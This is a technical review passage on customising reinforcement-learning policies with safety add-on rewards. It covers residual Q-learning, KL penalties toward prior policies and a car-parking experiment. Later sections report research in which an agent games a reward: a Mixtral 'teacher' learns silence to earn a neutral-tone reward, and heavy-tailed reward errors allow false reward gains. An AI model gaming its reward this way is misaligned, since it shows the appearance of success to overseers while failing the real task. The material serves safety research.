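After L, the best action for the basic task is worth 5 and the best action for the add-on task is worth 0, but the best single action for both tasks combined has a total value of 0. The gap is 5, so the value of L lies between 0 and 5, and its actual value is 0. The corresponding regret bound is also 5. The actual loss is 3, because the agent takes L and then stops when it could have taken R.

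These results hold for random transitions and any positive weights, but they assume exact solutions to the separate tasks. Adamczyk and colleagues also give versions for approximate solutions. The guarantee weakens quickly in long tasks because the overestimate can be as large as the biggest per-step gap divided by 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99, a gap of 0.1 per step allows an error of 10.

For soft policies, they prove the upper limit for weights that add up to 1, and a footnote extends it to larger weights. The extension is correct for a plain entropy bonus over a finite set of actions, but it does not always hold for the objective in their paper, which instead penalizes divergence from a reference policy. For example, if a state has two actions with rewards 1 and 0, and the reference policy chooses them with equal probability, the state's value at temperature 1 is 0.62. Doubling both rewards raises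 the value to 1.43, which is more than twice 0.62.

Bounds like these can also help with training. A Q-network learned a small maze faster when Adamczyk and colleagues kept its estimates within the permitted range. The same could be done in residual Q-learning with a finite set of actions, where an existing Q_A gives an upper bound on Q_R.

### The exact correction

Hunt, Barreto and colleagues (2019), in *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction*, replaced the bound with an equation. They call the averaged Q-function "optimistic" because it assumes that the agent can collect the best returns of both tasks at once. For equal weights and temperature α, the exact overestimate C satisfies

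C(s, a) = −αγ · E[ log Σ √( π₁(a′|s′) · π₂(a′|s′) ) · exp( −C(s′, a′)/α ) ]

where the sum covers the whole product. Subtracting C from the averaged Q-function gives the true Q-function of the averaged task. Other weights b and 1 − b replace the square root with π₁ to the power b times π₂ to the power 1 − b.

The sum for the short route is 0.0885. Minus its logarithm is 2.42, and 2.50 − 2.42 gives the true value of 0.08.

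In the notation of residual Q-learning, the correction is Q_A − Q_R, the add-on value learned alone minus the residual value. For L it is 0 − (−5) = 5, about twice the 2.42 above because the rewards are now added instead of averaged. Hunt and colleagues train one network for each task's Q-function and another for the correction, while residual Q-learning learns the corrected value directly.

For a single new requirement, the direct method looks simpler to me. The separate correction is more useful when the weights are undecided, because Hunt and colleagues train one network that takes b as an input and covers every weighting of the two rewards. They also tried learning the correction only for b = ½ and multiplying it by 4b(1 − b) for other weights. This takes less computation and did almost as well in most of their tests. Learning the correction becomes harder with more than two tasks.

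*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* extends the correction from weighted sums to any bounded function of the separate rewards. One experiment used a maze task that rewarded reaching either the left wall or the bottom wall. When training started from the solutions for the two walls, the correction converged much faster than a Q-function learned from scratch. Combining old solutions can therefore reduce training even when the combination isn't good enough to act on by itself.

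### When addition works

Adding separately learned Q-functions is exact in a one-step task. There are no later actions on which the two policies could differ, so each Q-function is just its immediate reward, and their sum is the reward of the combined task. *Lever* (2026), a system for reusing trained policies without further training, adds weighted Q-values when the discount is zero. For any larger discount, the combined values must be recomputed with the Bellman equation, which the paper describes as impractical for reuse at scale without new data.

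In longer tasks with deterministic policies, adding the separately learned value functions gives the exact combined value if every later state has an action that is best for both objectives. This includes states where all actions are equally good for one objective. An add-on requirement that the agent can satisfy without doing worse at the basic task meets this condition, though such requirements are also the easiest to satisfy by other methods.

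Haarnoja and colleagues had good results with tasks of this kind. In a simulation, one policy pushed a cylinder to a given horizontal position and another pushed it to a given vertical position. The combined policy left the cylinder an average of 0.09 to 0.15 units from the target, depending on which of three targets was used, compared with 0.11 to 0.18 for policies trained directly on the combined task. Each original policy's goal involved only one coordinate, so the two rarely conflicted.

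They also combined a policy for stacking Lego blocks with one for avoiding an obstacle on a real robot arm. In ten attempts each, the stacking policy hit the obstacle every time but still stacked the blocks in three, and the avoidance policy never stacked them. The combined policy avoided the obstacle and stacked the blocks in all ten. This is encouraging for safety, but the avoidance policy also earned reward for moving towards the target block, so it had learned to get around the obstacle on the way there. A policy trained only to avoid collisions could have stayed still. Li and colleagues' advice to include known parts of the basic task in the add-on reward would have a similar effect here.

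Some researchers accept the error in exchange for speed. *Composable Energy Policies for Reactive Motion Generation and Reinforcement Learning* (Urain, Li and colleagues, 2021) chooses a robot arm's next movement by multiplying the probabilities from several policies, such as one for reaching a target and one for avoiding obstacles, which is equivalent to adding their logarithms. An action that any one policy makes very unlikely gets a low score. This works better than the older practice of adding the movements themselves, where a push to the left and a push to the right can cancel out. But the method chooses one movement at a time, and such reactive methods don't guarantee that the arm will find a route to the target.

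Value functions also combine exactly in some special classes of task. Many of these exact results concern "or" combinations, where the agent may satisfy either objective. A safety requirement needs an "and" combination, because a robot must both reach the target and avoid the obstacle.

The Boolean Task Algebra (Nangue Tasse et al., 2020) does handle "and", along with "or" and "not". It covers tasks with deterministic transitions and no discount, whose rewards differ only at the goal states where an episode ends. The agent learns how to reach each goal separately, and combining tasks only changes which goals count as desirable. *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra* (Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof, 2026) proves that two learned value functions are enough for every such combination, however many goals there are. One is for the task in which every goal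 is desirable, and the other is for the task in which none is. The paper also gives a counterexample with random transitions, in which each set of desirable goals may need its own optimal policy, so the number of policies can grow exponentially with the number of goals.

A penalty for touching a line on the way to a parking slot falls outside this class, because the agent incurs it before reaching the goal. An extension called Skill Machines gets around this by adding a record of violated constraints to the state, so that parking cleanly and parking after touching a line become different goals. Someone must specify the goals, so the extension doesn't help when the only information about the basic task is a policy.

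### Generalised policy improvement

Greedy combination goes wrong by adding values that no single policy can achieve. A more cautious method uses only values that some existing policy does achieve. Barreto, Munos and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, call it generalised policy improvement. It evaluates each existing policy πᵢ on the full new reward, which gives the expected return of taking action a and then following πᵢ. The agent then takes the action with the highest value under any of the policies:

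choose the a that maximises max over i of Q^πᵢ(s, a)

From every state, the resulting policy is at least as good on the new reward as the best existing policy. It can be better than all of them because the agent can switch between policies as it goes. Hunt and colleagues proved the same guarantee for soft policies that choose actions with probability proportional to exp( maxᵢ Q^πᵢ(s, a)/α ), with the entropy bonus counted as part of the value.

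Successor features avoid most of the work of evaluating every policy again for each new reward. Suppose every reward of interest is a weighted sum of a few measured quantities, such as progress towards the slot and contact with the lines. For each policy, the agent learns the expected discounted total of each quantity. The policy's value on a new reward is then the sum of those totals, weighted as in the new reward. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) classes such methods as compositional because they learn an intermediate quantity and rebuild the value function from it, while direct methods learn a value function that takes the reward as an input. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* extends the guarantees to rewards that aren't weighted sums of a fixed set of quantities.

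Evaluating a policy on the combined reward normally requires knowing the basic reward, but there is an exception when the only existing policy is the prior policy and it is a soft optimum. With ω and all temperatures at 1, its value on the combined reward is its own Q-function plus Q^π_R(s, a), the add-on reward that the agent can expect if it takes a and then carries on with the prior policy. The improved policy is therefore

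π′(a|s) ∝ π(a|s) · exp( Q^π_R(s, a) )

This is as easy to use as the greedy combination and needs no more information. It differs only in the assumption about the future used to compute the add-on value. The table compares the possible assumptions in the two-route example.

| Later choices assumed in the add-on value | Add-on value of L | Takes L | Success rate | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
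| None (prior policy alone) | not used | 88.2% | 99.4% | 87.6% |
| The safest ones (greedy combination) | 0 | 88.2% | 12.4% | 0.6% |
| The prior policy's | −9.93 | 0.04% | over 99.9% | under 0.001% |
| The customised policy's, with lost basic reward included (residual Q-learning) | −5 | 4.8% | 95.3% | 0.03% |

The prior policy would almost certainly break the rule after taking L, so the value of L is close to the full penalty of −10, and the agent avoids it. The success rate is higher than for residual Q-learning, but this is partly luck. Residual Q-learning is optimal for an objective that also rewards randomness, so it sometimes takes the short route at random. Greedy combination exaggerates the danger, which happens to suppress these random visits.

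The same caution is a disadvantage when the best plan involves a later choice that no existing policy would make. Suppose the short route also has an action c, a careful maneuver that earns a basic reward of 4 and incurs a penalty of 0.5 for passing close to the line. Its total of 3.5 is better than the 3 available on the long route. After L, a deterministic task policy would take a and a deterministic safety policy would take b. Generalised policy improvement therefore values L at 0, the higher of −5 and 0, and sends the agent along the long route. The greedy combination takes L for the wrong reason, but it then chooses c at the last step, where addition is exact, and so finds the best plan.

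The guarantee is also weak when the available policies are poor. If one parking policy often touches the lines and the other never moves, the result is only guaranteed to score at least as well as the better of the two on the combined reward, and that score may be low. *Lever* has a rougher method for neural-network policies, which follows whichever policy has the highest value estimate at each decision. The guarantee applies to this method only if those estimates are for the new combined reward.

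Hunt and colleagues tested both approaches in a grid world with pairs of tasks. When one task rewarded going left and the other going right, generalised policy improvement did well by choosing one direction, but an agent using the averaged Q-function failed to commit to either. When the tasks rewarded going left and going up, the averaged Q-function did well, but generalised policy improvement did not consistently collect both rewards.

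Both methods failed on a third pair of tasks. Each task gave a reward of 1 at its own location near the bottom-left corner, and both gave 0.75 in the top-right corner. When the two rewards are averaged, the top-right corner is best, since it gives 0.75 and the other locations give only 0.5. But both original policies head for the bottom left, so neither shows how to reach the top right, and the averaged Q-function overestimates the value of the bottom left as if the agent could collect both rewards of 1. With the exact correction, the agent went to the top right. The correction also led to the best location in versions with a simulated arm and a four-legged robot, although generalised policy improvement usually found it too on the four-legged robot.

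## Penalising divergence from the prior policy

Many fine-tuning methods don't use a Q-function for the basic task. They train the policy on the new reward and penalize it for moving away from the prior policy, usually in proportion to the KL divergence. Where the penalty is applied determines what the method optimizes. *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2019) distinguishes two options. "Policy regularization" applies the penalty only when the algorithm updates the policy. A "value penalty" also enters the critic's target, so an action loses value if it leads to divergence later. If r_R is the only reward, policy regularization produces the greedy combination, while the value penalty can have the same optimum as residual Q-learning.

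### A penalty in the policy update only

Let Q̃(s, a) be the add-on reward that the agent can expect if it takes action a and then carries on with its current policy. In each state, the update looks for the policy π̃ that maximizes

Σ π̃(a|s) · Q̃(s, a) − λ · KL( π̃ ‖ π )

where λ is the weight of the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero, as in the derivation of the soft policy, gives

π̃(a|s) ∝ π(a|s) · exp( Q̃(s, a)/λ )

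Li and colleagues also include an entropy bonus with temperature α̂, which changes the exponent to (Q̃ + λ log π)/(α̂ + λ). With or without this bonus, the result is the greedy formula with λ as the prior weight. The penalty affects the current choice, but the critic's values include only add-on reward, so they omit the basic reward that later choices will give up.

*AWAC* (2020), which improves a policy starting from recorded data, restrains the policy in this way. It raises the probability of recorded actions according to how much better than average the critic rates them. This suits its intended use, where the critic learns the task reward and the restraint only keeps training stable. Using the same update with r_R as the critic's only reward causes problems.

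In the two-route example with λ = 1 and no entropy bonus, the policy stops 99.3% of the time once it is on the short route, so the average penalty after L is only 0.07. The choice at the start therefore barely changes. The policy takes L 87.4% of the time, succeeds in 13.2% of episodes and breaks the rule in 0.6%.

Longer training can make this worse. Suppose the program starts from the prior policy, computes the critic exactly, and then updates the policy in every state. The first critic evaluates the prior policy, which nearly always breaks the rule after L. After the first update, the policy therefore avoids L and succeeds in over 99.9% of episodes. But it has also learned to stop on the short route, so the second critic rates L as almost harmless. The success rate then falls to 13.2% and stays there.

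### A penalty in the reward

Now put the penalty into the reward at every step, with weight β:

r_R(s, a) + β log π(a|s) − β log π̂(a|s)

Averaged over the actions of the customised policy π̂, this is the average add-on reward minus β · KL(π̂ ‖ π). But the last term, averaged in the same way, is also β times the entropy of π̂. Maximizing the penalized reward is therefore soft reinforcement learning at temperature β, with r_R + β log π as the reward. (If the prior policy is uniform, log π is a constant and only the ordinary entropy bonus remains.)

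Residual Q-learning with ω′ = α̂ = β has the same optimum, because adding β log π to both sides of its equation gives the soft Bellman equation for this reward.

*Know Your Boundaries* (2022) proves a more general version. For any penalty p(s, a) on actions, soft policy iteration with that penalty is the same as policy iteration with a KL penalty towards the policy proportional to exp(−p). For example, a hand-written penalty on hard braking is equivalent to a KL penalty towards a policy that seldom brakes hard. Choosing p = −log π, where π is the prior policy, gives the KL penalty towards the prior policy.

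In the two-route example with β = 1, the short route has a value of −5, as in residual Q-learning. The expected penalty for breaking the rule accounts for 0.07 of the 5 units, and the other 4.93 is the future divergence from stopping where the prior would have carried on. The update-only version leaves out the 4.93. When the value includes it, the policy again succeeds in 95.3% of episodes and breaks the rule in 0.03%.

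The policy's total divergence from the prior is higher with the update-only penalty, averaging 4.31 per episode compared with 2.08 when the penalty is in the reward. With the update-only penalty, the policy follows the prior almost exactly on the first choice, which leads it to a state where it has to depart sharply.

Raising the weight doesn't fix this, because it exchanges failures for violations:

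| Weight (λ or β) | Update only: success rate | Update only: violation rate | In the reward: success rate | In the reward: violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.2% | 0.6% | 95.3% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 81.0% | 19.0% | 95.5% | 4.5% |
| 3 | 95.1% | 26.1% | 96.2% | 20.1% |

### Separating the prior weight from the temperature

The penalty weight β sets both the weight on the basic reward and the customised policy's temperature. Since ω′ = ωα, the basic reward has weight ω = β/α, and the temperature is β. Wang and colleagues point out that if β equals α, the prior policy's temperature, the KL-penalised policy is the soft optimum for exactly r + r_R. They see this as a better justification for the penalty than the usual intuition that a fine-tuned model shouldn't drift too far from the original.

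In a task with deterministic transitions, a KL penalty only reweights the prior policy's paths according to their add-on reward, because it ties ω′ to α̂. Paths with equal add-on reward so keep the same relative probabilities. In the two-route example, the prior takes the long route in 11.85% of episodes and stops on the short route in 0.59%, and neither path breaks the rule. The customised policy therefore stops in at least 4.7% of episodes, however small β is. With ω′ at 1 and α̂ at 0.5, the policy can favour the long route over stopping more strongly than the prior did, and it succeeds in 99.75% of episodes.

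Wang and colleagues' residual policy gradient keeps ω′ and α̂ separate. They tested it with PPO on three simulated robots. The add-on reward penalised the angle of one joint in Half Cheetah, as if its motor were broken, and rewarded height in Hopper and sideways movement in Ant. "Greedy PPO", which is plain fine-tuning and not the greedy combination, sets ω′ to 0, so the policy trains on the add-on reward alone. "KL PPO" sets ω′ equal to α̂, and residual PPO tunes them separately. The full policy, which serves as a reference, trains on the original and add-on rewards together.

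| Robot and reward | Prior policy | Greedy PPO | KL PPO | Residual PPO | Full policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah, basic | 5,897 | −1,150 | 5,776 | 5,845 | 6,011 |
| Half Cheetah, total | 5,357 | −1,314 | 5,419 | 5,488 | 5,556 |
| Hopper, basic | 3,689 | 2,224 | 2,400 | 2,952 | 3,669 |
| Hopper, total | 5,134 | 3,715 | 3,864 | 4,401 | 5,143 |
| Ant, basic | 4,581 | 726 | 369 | 1,341 | 3,543 |
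| Ant, total | 4,875 | 4,341 | 4,019 | 5,568 | 6,185 |

Residual PPO has a higher total than KL PPO on all three robots, but on Half Cheetah the difference is smaller than the spread between episodes, and the average joint angle is the same. On Hopper, the unmodified prior policy outperforms every method that lacks the basic reward. On Ant, residual PPO raises the total by giving up 71% of the basic reward, which is not a success if the robot must still do its original task. The full policy's results show that residual PPO could have kept far more of that reward.

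In theory, KL PPO should have done best, since its settings correspond to exactly r + r_R. Wang and colleagues attribute its results to prior policies that are neither optimal nor properly soft. Their own policies are an example, since each uses a single spread for its actions in all states to keep training stable. As a result, log π depends only on the squared distance from the usual action. A policy of this form can't represent a second-best route, and tuning an extra setting can't supply that information, though it can compensate for some of the mismatch.

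### Same optimum, different training

In their four main environments, Li and colleagues set α̂ equal to ω′ except for the parking policy trained by reinforcement learning, where the program adjusted α̂ automatically. Most of their residual Q-learning results are therefore for a KL-penalized objective. Yet, puzzlingly, the car failed to learn to park when they added the KL penalty to the reward and used ordinary soft actor-critic.

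They suggest that a policy can be close to the prior in probability without completing the task. This is true, but it can't explain the failure if the weights match, because residual Q-learning then has the same optimum. Their other explanation, that log π is hard for the critic to learn, is more convincing. The actor then learns about the prior policy only through an inaccurate critic, whereas residual soft actor-critic gives it log π directly.

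Two implementation details can add to the problem. Standard soft actor-critic has its own entropy bonus, which raises the temperature above β unless it is removed. And if the program stores each reward when it collects the data, the log π̂ term in that reward soon comes from an outdated policy. PPO avoids this by collecting new data for each round of updates.

A KL penalty can also be split between the critic and the actor. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu et al., 2022) describes an actor-critic algorithm in which the critic includes only future divergence and the actor's loss includes the present divergence. With r_R as the reward, this critic learns Q_R, and the algorithm is residual soft actor-critic with ω′ = α̂.

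### Overconfident priors

Even this version can fail if the prior policy is too sure of itself. Rudner and Lu's group studied the usual kind of cloned policy, a neural network that outputs the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a Gaussian over actions. For such a policy,

log π(a|s) = −(a − μ)²/(2σ²) − log σ + constant

and the slope of log π with respect to the action has size |a − μ|/σ². Training multiplies this slope by the weight of the penalty and uses it to pull the new policy towards the prior. If the two policies' actions differ by 0.5, the slope is 2 at σ = 0.5 but 200 at σ = 0.05.

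A strong pull towards the prior policy is appropriate in states where the demonstrator was consistent. But Rudner and colleagues found that σ also shrinks almost to zero in states far from any demonstration, where μ is little more than a guess and σ should be larger. In those states, the penalty puts the new policy under enormous pressure to copy arbitrary actions. A new safety requirement is likely to send the policy into such states.

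One experiment isolated the effect of the prior's variance by fixing the prior's mean, which reached 60% of optimal performance, and lowering only the variance from 0.01 to 0.001. As the variance fell, the KL penalty and the gradients exploded and the learned policy's returns dropped. Even smaller variances caused arithmetic overflow.

None of the obvious repairs fully solved the problem. Setting a minimum variance of about 0.01 didn't help, because it prevents extremely large values but doesn't make the policy less certain in unfamiliar states. Adding an entropy bonus during cloning and averaging several networks helped only partly. A Laplace distribution has heavier tails, so its slope grows as 1/σ instead of 1/σ², but training with it still failed on two tasks with a simulated robot hand.

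Their remedy is to replace the network with a Gaussian process, which predicts an action from the similarity between the present state and the recorded ones. Its variance is small near the demonstrations and rises further away. On a door-opening task with 25 demonstrations, they compared priors that differed only in variance. The mean they shared achieved about 80% success by itself. The new policy reached nearly 100% success with the Gaussian process's variance, but with variances from neural networks it never got above 20% and later deteriorated. The complete method reached a stable 90% within 100,000 steps, while AWAC needed four times as many.

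The extra computation lengthened a round of Half Cheetah training from 12 seconds to 16 with 1,000 recorded steps, and to 47 with 15,000. All these experiments trained on the task's own reward, so they measure stability and speed, not how well a policy keeps an old skill while it learns a new rule. The mechanism still applies to customisation, because the actor's objective in residual soft actor-critic includes ω′ log π and so inherits the same slope. The special network layer in Scherer and colleagues' 2026 robot experiments addresses the same weakness and works with larger policies.

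For a diffusion policy, computing log π for a finished action takes a lot of work. *Behavior-Regularized Diffusion Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead adds up the KL divergence over the steps that turn random noise into an action. Each step has a simple, computable distribution, and the new and prior policies start from the same noise. The paper proves that this penalty gives the same optimum as the ordinary KL penalty on actions.

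### What closeness guarantees

The KL divergence does limit violations, though less tightly than one might hope. Suppose the prior policy breaks a rule in a share p of episodes and the new policy in a share q, and let D be the divergence summed over an episode. Sorting episodes into "violation" and "no violation" can't increase the divergence, so

q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log( (1 − q)/(1 − p) ) ≤ D

At D = 0 this gives q = p, so staying close to the prior policy preserves only the safety it already has. If the parking car touches the lines in 42% of episodes under the prior policy, a policy close to it will touch them at about the same rate, and reducing the rate to 4% requires a divergence of at least 0.39.

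Even that protection weakens quickly. With a prior violation rate of 0.1% and a divergence of 0.1, the new rate can be as high as 3.7%. The total divergence over the episode also matters, not the average per step. A divergence of 0.1 at each of 100 steps adds up to 10, which is enough to make an event certain when the prior policy produces it once in 22,000 episodes. The resulting harm depends on the environment. *BRAC+* (2021) includes a proof that the Q-values of two policies can differ by any amount even when the KL divergence between them is small.

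### When the prior is only an imitation

A team that clones a careful driver wants its new policy to stay close to the driver, but it can only penalise divergence from the clone. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a policy can stay close to the clone without staying close to the driver. Suppose the driver never crosses a certain line, but the clone crosses it 1% of the time because the data can't rule it out. The divergence of the driver from the clone is only 0.01. A new policy identical to the clone has zero divergence from the clone but infinite divergence from the driver.

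The paper's main theorem concerns an idealized imitator that considers every computer program consistent with the demonstrations and gives shorter ones more weight. For each program that behaves like the demonstrator, a slightly longer one does the same until some new event happens, then pursues the reward by any means. Since the event has never occurred, the demonstrations are consistent with both programs, and the imitator must give the longer one some probability. A reinforcement-learning agent can wait for the event and then act as the longer program would. Its divergence from the imitator increases by only about the length of the extra code, and more training data raises that amount only if it makes simple new events harder to find.

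A further experiment tested for a similar effect in a language model, Mixtral-8x7B. The model played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's reply had a positive tone. An ordinary per-word KL penalty was hard to tune because it was either too weak to matter once the model found a good strategy or too strong for the model to learn anything. The experiment therefore used a fixed total KL divergence for the whole conversation, measured in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

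With 20 nats of total divergence from the original model, the model learned to say nothing. Its silence led to empty replies, which the scoring program rated as neutral, and continuing the pattern added almost no further divergence. With 10 nats, the model moved partway toward this behavior. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the original model to the 10-nat version in 85% of comparisons and to the 20-nat version in 89%. Longer conversations with the same total divergence didn't weaken the effect.

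Like the parking car that avoids every line by standing still, the silent teacher scores well on the only reward available with a simple but useless behavior. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment supports parts of their argument but not the theorem itself, since Mixtral is not an ideal imitator and the silent strategy is simple for reasons other than maximizing reward.

Other measures of distance can be worse than the KL divergence. With a limit on total variation, which compares probabilities by subtraction, only the actions that maximize the reward gain probability, even if the prior is perfectly trustworthy. Limiting the KL divergence at least prevents the new policy from taking actions that have zero probability under the prior.

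Their proposed fix changes the imitator instead. The new imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible model of the demonstrator assigns to it. With high probability, it then gives no action a higher probability than the demonstrator did, so a limit on divergence from the imitator also limits divergence from the demonstrator. Where the models differ, the probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the agent asks for help. Nobody can compute this imitator exactly, and as of 2024 they had no practical approximation to test.

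### When the reward is wrong

Cohen and colleagues assume that near-maximal reward is bad. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) model the reward as the true benefit plus an error, and find that the outcome depends on how often the error is extreme.

Suppose that, under the prior policy, the chance of an error above t in the reward is 1/t³. A new policy that produces errors above 1,000 in 1% of episodes gains at least 10 in average reward, with a divergence of 0.15. If it instead produces errors above a million in one episode out of 100,000, the gain is still at least 10, but the divergence is only 0.0003. With such heavy-tailed errors, a policy can gain arbitrarily large false reward with almost no divergence, while actually being no better than the prior policy. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true benefit, the penalty works, and relaxing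 it brings real improvement.

Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models trained to score text, and both appeared to be light-tailed. Using the highest-scoring text they could find in 1% of replies would have added 13 nats of divergence with almost no gain in reward. But they doubt that the independence condition holds in practice, and without it a light tail does not guarantee a good outcome.

This failure shouldn't affect a hand-written safety reward of minus 1 per violation, because no behavior can score above zero. A safety reward learned from people has no upper limit unless someone sets one. Kwa and colleagues note that bounding the reward prevents the failure but can distort the objective when the true stakes are extreme.

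### Closeness to what?

All these limits assume a fixed prior policy. Some algorithms instead restrict the distance from the *previous* version of the policy. PPO does this by clipping the ratio between new and old action probabilities. AWAC keeps the policy near the data observed so far, which increasingly comes from the new policy. Such restrictions make training more stable but don't limit the total change. If each update moves the mean of a Gaussian policy by a tenth of a standard deviation, the divergence per update is 0.005. After 100 updates in the same direction, the mean has moved by ten standard deviations, and the divergence from the starting policy is 50. Residual PPO limits each update by clipping and also includes the term ω′ log π, which always refers to the original policy.

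Recent robot experiments suggest that distance from the original policy matters in practice, even if closeness guarantees little. In *Noise Space Learning for VLA Adaptation*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) freeze a large robot policy and train a small network to choose the random noise from which the policy generates actions. The resulting actions can diverge from the original policy's no more than the chosen noise diverges from the standard distribution. This gives a usable measure of closeness for a policy whose action probabilities are hard to compute.

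In simulation, a soft actor-critic version with a cap on the size of the noise reached 93.4% success with one robot model, compared with 32.0% without the cap. With another model, removing the cap reduced success from 66.6% to 56.6%. Versions that used PPO or imitated successful runs did well without a cap, so the need for one depends on the learning algorithm.

Lu and colleagues observed that on physical robots, noise far from the standard distribution accompanied unsafe motions and emergency stops, although it had been acceptable in simulation. In a bead-placing task, the soft actor-critic version made the arm touch the table while its noise was close to the cap and its critics gave different value estimates for the actions it chose. For the main comparison, they used the version that imitates successful runs, which raised average success on four tasks from 37.5% to 71.3%. That comparison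 measured success and training time but not how often the arm did something unsafe.

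## Success and violation rates in experiments

The parking experiment by Li and colleagues (2023) appears to be the only one that compares residual Q-learning, greedy combination and training on the full reward on the same task, with both a success rate and a violation rate for each method.

### The parking experiment

The car drives in highway-env, a package of simple driving simulations. At every step, the policy receives the car's state and the target state, and sets the acceleration and steering. The basic reward is the negative of a weighted distance between the two states, so the total reward is higher when the car gets close to its target quickly.

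Li and colleagues customised two prior policies. They trained the first with soft actor-critic on the basic reward for 800,000 steps. They trained the second only on the first policy's behavior, using generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) and at least 10,000 demonstration episodes. In GAIL, a classifier learns to tell the imitator's behavior from the demonstrator's, and the imitator learns to make the two indistinguishable. Because the demonstrator was a program with a known reward rather than a person, the researchers could measure how well the policies still performed the basic task after customisation.

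Residual soft actor-critic used the same training settings as the prior policy, except that the prior weight was ten times higher for the first 100,000 steps. The researchers also trained a reference policy on the basic and add-on rewards together, then ran each policy for 4,000 episodes.

| Policy | Success rate | Non-violation rate | Both in the same episode | Average basic reward | Average add-on reward |
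|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior trained on the reward | 99.09% | 57.61% | 56.7–57.6% | −7.08 | −1.55 |
| Greedy, from that prior | 84.07% | 70.39% | 54.5–70.4% | −7.38 | −0.26 |
| Residual, from that prior | 98.73% | 96.09% | 94.8–96.1% | −7.60 | −0.03 |
| Prior trained by imitation | 70.91% | 11.27% | 0–11.3% | −12.37 | −4.94 |
| Greedy, from the imitation prior | 69.06% | 48.79% | 17.9–48.8% | −7.63 | −0.49 |
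| Residual, from the imitation prior | 83.59% | 66.07% | 49.7–66.1% | −7.93 | −0.32 |
| Trained on the full reward | 99.34% | 74.24% | 73.6–74.2% | −6.81 | −0.38 |

Starting from the reward-trained prior, residual Q-learning cut the violation rate from 42.4% to 3.9% and lowered the success rate by about a third of a point. With 4,000 episodes, the standard error of a rate near 99% is under 0.2 points, so the drop in success could be chance. Greedy combination lowered the success rate by 15 points and still had a violation rate of 29.6%. These differences are far too large to come from the choice of evaluation episodes, though results from a second training run could differ by more than the evaluation error.

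Li and colleagues' example runs look much like the two-route example. The residual car takes a very different route from the prior policy's and parks without touching a line. The greedy car gets stuck and never reaches the slot, as expected when the critic leaves out the basic reward lost by stopping.

### How many episodes were both successful and clean

Li and colleagues report only separate success and violation rates, so the fourth column of the table shows the lowest and highest possible shares of episodes that succeeded without a violation. For the residual policy, 1.27% of episodes failed and 3.91% had a violation, so at most 5.18% had either problem and at least 94.8% succeeded without a violation.

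For the greedy policy, the share of good episodes could be anywhere from 54.5% to 70.4%, so customisation may have done slightly worse than the prior policy's 57% or clearly better. The share depends on how often failures and violations occurred in the same episodes. If the greedy car usually fails by stopping before it reaches a line, most of its failures involve no violation, and the true share is near the lower end. The example run suggests this, but one run is weak evidence.

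With the imitation prior, the lowest possible share for residual Q-learning (49.7%) is just above the highest possible share for greedy combination (48.8%). Residual Q-learning therefore has the higher share whatever the overlap, but the smallest possible margin, 0.9 percentage points, is about the size of the sampling error.

The average penalties reported for all four customised policies seem too small for their violation rates. If every step in breach incurs a penalty of 1, the average penalty per episode must be at least the share of episodes with a breach. The greedy policy from the reward-trained prior, for example, has violations in 29.6% of episodes but an average add-on reward of only −0.26. The reported rewards may have been discounted, or the program may have counted violations and penalties differently. The mismatches are between one and four points, too small to affect the main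 comparison.

### The safest policy did not have the highest reward

In theory, residual Q-learning finds the same policy as training on the full reward. But in the experiment, the policy trained on the full reward had a violation rate of 25.8%, more than six times the residual policy's. The average rewards don't support poor full-reward training as the explanation.

For the reward-trained prior, Li and colleagues set ω′ equal to the prior's temperature, so the weight ω on the basic reward was 1 and the combined reward was r + r_R. Adding the two rewards' averages gives −8.63 for the prior policy, −7.64 for the greedy policy, −7.63 for the residual policy and −7.19 for the policy trained on the full reward. The full-reward policy had the highest total because it earned 0.79 more basic reward than the residual policy and incurred only 0.35 more in penalties. These sums ignore the entropy bonus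 and may differ from the discounted returns that the algorithms maximized, so small differences between them mean little.

Maximizing the objective therefore didn't require a violation rate as low as 4%. The penalty of 1 per step was low enough that a policy could score better by touching the lines in a quarter of its episodes. The residual policy was safer than that, which Li and colleagues attribute to approximation errors in the value and policy networks. An equally faithful implementation with better networks might park faster and violate more. Setting a higher penalty would be a more reliable way to get the 96% figure than depending on these errors.

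The sums also complicate the comparison with greedy combination, since the greedy and residual policies are tied. With the imitation prior, the greedy policy's sum is slightly higher, −8.12 against −8.25. The paper states that residual Q-learning beat greedy combination on both the basic and the add-on objective. It did have better success and non-violation rates, but the greedy policy had the better average basic reward with both priors. This is probably because the basic reward depends on distance. A car that stops just short of the slot loses little at each step, while one that takes a longer route to avoid violations starts out farther away. The success rate is a better measure for a user who wants the car parked.

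### Two versions that never learned to park

Ordinary soft actor-critic failed at parking when Li and colleagues put either the KL penalty or ω′ log π into the reward. Its success rate across four runs stayed close to zero throughout training.

The second objective is equivalent to the one that residual soft actor-critic solved, so something in the optimization must have prevented learning. A plausible cause is the difficulty of learning log π through the critic. The early training schedule may also have contributed. The group describes the tenfold prior weight, which was meant to make the new policy copy the prior first, only for residual Q-learning. If the other versions trained without it, they had far less help in learning to park.

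The residual policy gradient of Wang and colleagues supports this reading, because it did learn with the same log-likelihood term in the reward. They used PPO and also started from the prior policy's weights, so the new policy could do the basic task from the first step. They didn't test parking, and they measured rewards rather than violation rates. The near-zero result is therefore evidence about one training setup and doesn't show that KL penalties in the reward can't preserve a skill.

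### Three easier tasks

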